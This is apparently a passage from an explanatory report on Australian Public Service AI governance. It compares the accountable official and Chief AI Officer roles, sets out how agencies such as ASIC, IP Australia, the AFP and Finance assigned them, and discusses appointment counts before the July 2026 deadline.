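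Those figures predate the AI policy, so they describe the situation accountable officials inherited and can't be used to judge their performance. A data ethics assessment is also different from the risk rating that triggers notification. The Taxation Office agreed to complete the missing assessments and define responsibilities for each model.

The timetable for version 2.0 has temporarily weakened notification. Since December 2025 the duty to notify has depended on a use's inherent risk rating, but agencies do not have to begin the assessments that produce these ratings until 15 December 2026. An agency that waited until then could have no ratings, and therefore nothing to report, during the first year under the new standard.

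The DTA does not appear to have published the number of high-risk notifications it has received under either standard. The Department of Finance's May 2026 briefing gave the number of Chief AI Officer appointments but not the number of notifications. Even a published total would be hard to interpret without the registers, because an agency that has assessed everything and found no high risks sends no notices, and neither does an agency that has assessed nothing. Agencies must share their registers with the DTA but do not have to publish them.

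## Dividing the work with a Chief AI Officer

In November 2025 the APS AI Plan gave agencies a second senior AI role, the Chief AI Officer (CAIO). The accountable official answers for compliance with the AI policy, while the CAIO's job is to increase the agency's use of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *People*, the plan's chapter on staff, makes CAIOs responsible for overseeing adoption and experiments, sharing guidance with colleagues, and finding where AI could speed up services or save resources.

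An agency must give the whole Chief AI Officer (CAIO) job to one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top ranks of the public service. According to iTnews, Gallagher set the minimum at level 1, the lowest of those ranks. The CAIO does not need to be a technical expert. Information Age (2026), the Australian Computer Society's news site, understood that executives who took on the role would get no extra pay.

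Like the AI policy, the CAIO requirement applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, while corporate ones are only encouraged to comply. In practice, it reaches further into defence and intelligence than the policy does. GovAI's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service*, a page on the government's AI website, lists the agencies with a CAIO, including the Department of Defence, the Australian Signals Directorate and the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO). None of these three has to have an accountable official. An exempt agency can therefore have an executive who promotes AI and no official with a matching duty to govern it, unless it sets up its own controls. ASIO seems to have done so. It referred iTnews to a public document that gives decisions about AI to a senior delegate, who takes advice from staff with different expertise.

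### The two roles side by side

The Department of Finance explained the division of work in its information pack *Chief AI Officers*, dated 25 November 2025. The table combines the pack's comparison with the rules on appointment.

| Matter | Accountable official | Chief AI Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the role | AI policy, September 2024 | APS AI Plan, November 2025 |
| Main task | Carry out the AI policy within the agency | Drive the adoption of AI |
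| Focus | Governance and risk | Opportunity and change |
| Who can hold it | One person, several people or the chair of a body | One senior executive |
| Who receives the name | The DTA | AI Delivery and Enablement (AIDE), the function in Finance that guides and convenes CAIOs |

In the pack, Finance compares the accountable official to a brake and the CAIO to an accelerator. CAIOs are supposed to work with the "risk boundaries" that accountable officials set, but also to challenge risk aversion and the agency's usual processes. Neither Finance nor the DTA's 2025 standard specifies who decides when the two disagree about where a boundary lies. A serious dispute would probably go to the head of the agency.

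Finance's wording sometimes differs from that of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). Finance's pack makes accountable officials responsible for high-risk use cases, but the DTA's 2025 standard requires them only to report such uses, each of which has its own owner. If a high-risk system harmed someone, a reader of the pack might blame the accountable official for a system that somebody else owned. Agencies should follow the standard on this point, because the AI policy makes the standard mandatory and Finance labelled its pack "initial guidance".

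The Department of Finance's web page *Establishing Chief AI Officers for the APS* says accountable officials are answerable for implementing the APS AI Plan. That would put them in charge of spreading the use of AI, which is the CAIO's job. The wording is probably an editing mistake. In a longer version of the article, Alex Roberts of the department wrote that they are accountable for the AI policy, and the information pack says the same.

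### One person or two

Finance wants agencies to appoint different people as accountable official and Chief AI Officer "where possible". It argues that agencies make better decisions when they combine acceleration with risk management, because acceleration alone is reckless and risk management alone leads to stagnation. It also wants some executives whose main job is to push for opportunities, which is hard for someone who must also enforce the rules.

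The pack lists the advantages and drawbacks of giving the CAIO role to holders of various existing posts. According to the pack, an accountable official would bring strong governance and clear responsibility for outcomes, but might concentrate on compliance, stifle innovation and play little part in strategy. These drawbacks all concern too little adoption. The opposite danger is that an executive who has to show results from AI will not take its risks seriously enough. Finance only hints at this when it warns that anyone with both roles must manage the tension of being "both advocate and guardian".

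Agencies may still combine the roles, and Finance gives smaller organisations as an example. It recommends that they state explicitly what they expect of the person and how they will manage the tension. Finance doesn't suggest any methods or ask agencies to publish their answer. One method would be for a colleague who does not report to the official to approve the riskier uses. Small agencies can also separate the roles. The Commonwealth Grants Commission (CGC), which advises on sharing revenue among the states, appears to have a different person in each. The CGC's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* describes a CAIO who works with the accountable official to promote AI.

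IP Australia, which has about 1,100 staff, gave both roles to one person on principle. Its Deputy Director General had been the accountable official since November 2024 and became CAIO as well in February 2026. According to the ANAO, the agency thought two appointments would create "a dichotomy" between driving adoption and being accountable for risk, and that this would be inconsistent with its risk framework and "positive risk culture". On this view, the executive who wants the benefits of AI should also have to weigh the risks.

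The auditors did not criticise the decision, but suggested that IP Australia clarify what use case owners and committees are responsible for. However, a separate accountable official would have had a clear reason to press the agency to resume its paused risk assessments of older tools. The combined appointment did not create that backlog, which already existed in 2025.

The United States also relies on one person in each federal agency. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) made the agency's Chief AI Officer responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025) replaced that memo but kept the Chief AI Officer and required risk management for high-impact uses.

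### The arrangements agencies made

Of the 30 departments and agencies that iTnews contacted in December 2025, 14 disclosed their plans. Seven had given, or planned to give, the CAIO role to an existing senior executive, three wanted a standalone CAIO, and four had not decided. Thirteen agencies did not reply in time. The other three provided only general material. The DTA sent a link to the AI policy, and the Taxation Office and Home Affairs referred to a statement from Finance.

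In December 2025, Benjamin Lamont was both CAIO and accountable official at the Australian Federal Police (AFP). He was also its manager for technology, data and strategy, and the force described him as "effectively CIO". Lamont therefore ran much of the technology, promoted AI and answered for compliance with the AI policy. No other official had the specific job of objecting if he misjudged a risk.

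The corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), combined the roles and then separated them. In a statement dated 27 February 2026, it named its senior executive for data, analytics and AI as both accountable official and CAIO. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* records that on 4 September ASIC replaced that executive with the Executive Director for Digital, Data and Technology as accountable official and the Executive Director for Markets as CAIO.

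ASIC already had some protection under the combined arrangement, because an AI board approved use cases and recommended ways to reduce their risks. The new arrangement adds an accountable official who does not also have to promote AI. It also brings in a CAIO from outside the technology area, who may know better where AI would help the regulator's work. But the accountable official still runs technology, and may have to judge systems that their own area built or bought.

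The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry made its existing accountable official the CAIO. Its *Artificial Intelligence transparency statement*, modified on 16 February 2026, lists the Chief Digital and Data Officer as CAIO and the Chief Information and Security Officer as accountable official. Different people now hold the two roles, and a security chief is used to asking what could go wrong. But the new accountable official has to check work led by their predecessor, which could be difficult if colleagues still treat the CAIO as the authority on the rules.

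At the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the accountable official and the CAIO work at different levels of the same division. In December 2025 the CAIO was a level 1 executive who reported to the accountable official, Andrew Smorhun. This protects the accountable official's control over risk but weakens the CAIO's ability to promote AI adoption, since the CAIO can hardly override a superior's decision on risk and may be reluctant to challenge one. The arrangement is less effective against mistakes made by the division as a whole, because both officials belong to it.

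The Commonwealth Ombudsman has accountable officials separate from its CAIO, but the CAIO controls much of the approval process. Under the Ombudsman's transparency statement, the CAIO can approve low- and medium-risk uses after an impact assessment, and the executive committee considers high-risk ones. The two accountable officials have no stated part in these approvals. The CAIO, whose job is to promote AI, can therefore approve most proposals, so accurate risk ratings are especially important.

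The Department of Finance has given its accountable official and CAIO more equal standing. In December 2025 two accountable officials chaired its AI Governance Committee. By 2026 the accountable official and the CAIO chaired it jointly, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*. Both hold the same rank, First Assistant Secretary. The accountable official heads the technology division, and the CAIO heads AIDE, which promotes AI across government.

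Joint chairs have to discuss their disagreements in front of other senior executives, which makes it harder for one to ignore the other. Whichever chair wins the argument, Finance will not approve a use that still carries a medium or high risk after safeguards.

### A rush before the deadline

Most agencies reported their appointments in the few weeks before the end of June 2026. By 22 May, the Department of Finance knew of 42 Chief AI Officers, 37 of them in the 104 agencies that had to appoint one. Information Age reported that the total, including corporate entities, was 56 on 15 June and 113 on 29 June.

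By Finance's count, 104 of 106 bound agencies and 18 of 74 corporate entities had appointed a CAIO by the 1 July deadline. No Commonwealth company had reported an appointment. The number of bound agencies had probably risen from 104 because two new ones opened that week. The Australian Energy Regulator appointed a CAIO in time, but the National Environmental Protection Agency, which was only created on 1 July, did not. The Inspector-General of Taxation was the only established agency to miss the deadline, and it now appears on GovAI's list.

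Finance hoped its guidance would make each appointment "a deliberate decision". The late rush suggests that some agencies gave the title to a convenient executive, although others may have chosen early and told Finance late. The totals do not show how many CAIOs are also accountable officials, so they cannot show how many agencies have the two-person check Finance prefers.

### Does the new role weaken governance?

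Gallagher told a parliamentary hearing in late May 2026 that AI leadership had been "patchy" across agencies. She wanted agencies to treat the CAIO as a senior person responsible for driving the work, like a Chief Information Officer or Chief Operating Officer. At the same hearing, the secretary of Finance, Matt Yannopoulos, said the appointments were "not about distributing governance, or diluting it". He described CAIOs as advocates in each agency who would help his department promote safe and ethical use of AI.

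The formal rules support Yannopoulos. The 2025 standard transfers none of the accountable official's duties to the CAIO, and in May the Department of Finance wrote that accountable officials "retain responsibility for governance, assurance and oversight". The CAIO role can still affect governance in practice. The agriculture department moved an accountable official with more than a year's experience of the policy into the job of promoting AI, and the Ombudsman lets its CAIO approve uses of AI.

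The central funding also favours adoption. Over four years from 2025–26, Finance receives $28.9 million for AIDE, while the DTA receives $7.7 million to strengthen governance and set up the AI Review Committee. These sums exclude what agencies spend on their own officials, so they show the balance only at the centre of government.

iTnews argued that the plan puts CAIOs in "direct conflict" with accountable officials, who might end up having to restrain them. It saw the structure as the Labor government's attempt to reconcile two aims: catching up with the private sector, and preventing AI from doing more harm than good. Some conflict is part of Finance's design. Martin Stewart-Weeks, a fellow at the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, described it on the GovAI website as a "creative tension" between innovation and compliance.

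His advice to CAIOs shows how that tension could arise in everyday work. He urged them to look for early adopters who "haven't waited for permission" and not to hold them back, but also to call out legitimate risks. An accountable official would also want to find these employees, because the agency must register and assess any in-scope use they have started.

Social Cyber's concern that shared work blurs accountability also applies to this split. Its editorial adds that separate roles can give the people who deliver AI and the people who manage its risks different incentives. Finance sees that difference as the reason for having two people. The accountability concern is harder to answer, because agencies have divided the work in such different ways. The editorial calls for a dedicated mechanism to monitor, audit and report on how the arrangements perform. It is dated 4 May 2025, but it discusses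 the plan of November 2025 and the policy of that December, so the year is probably a misprint for 2026.

Social Cyber also criticised the order of the deadlines. Agencies had to settle their strategic position on AI by 15 June 2026 but did not need a CAIO until July, so a CAIO might have to deliver a strategy that somebody else had written. Agencies had reported only 56 CAIOs to Finance by 15 June, so at least 48 of the 104 bound agencies had not reported an appointment when their strategies were due. Agencies could appoint a CAIO earlier, and IP Australia did so four months before its strategy was due.
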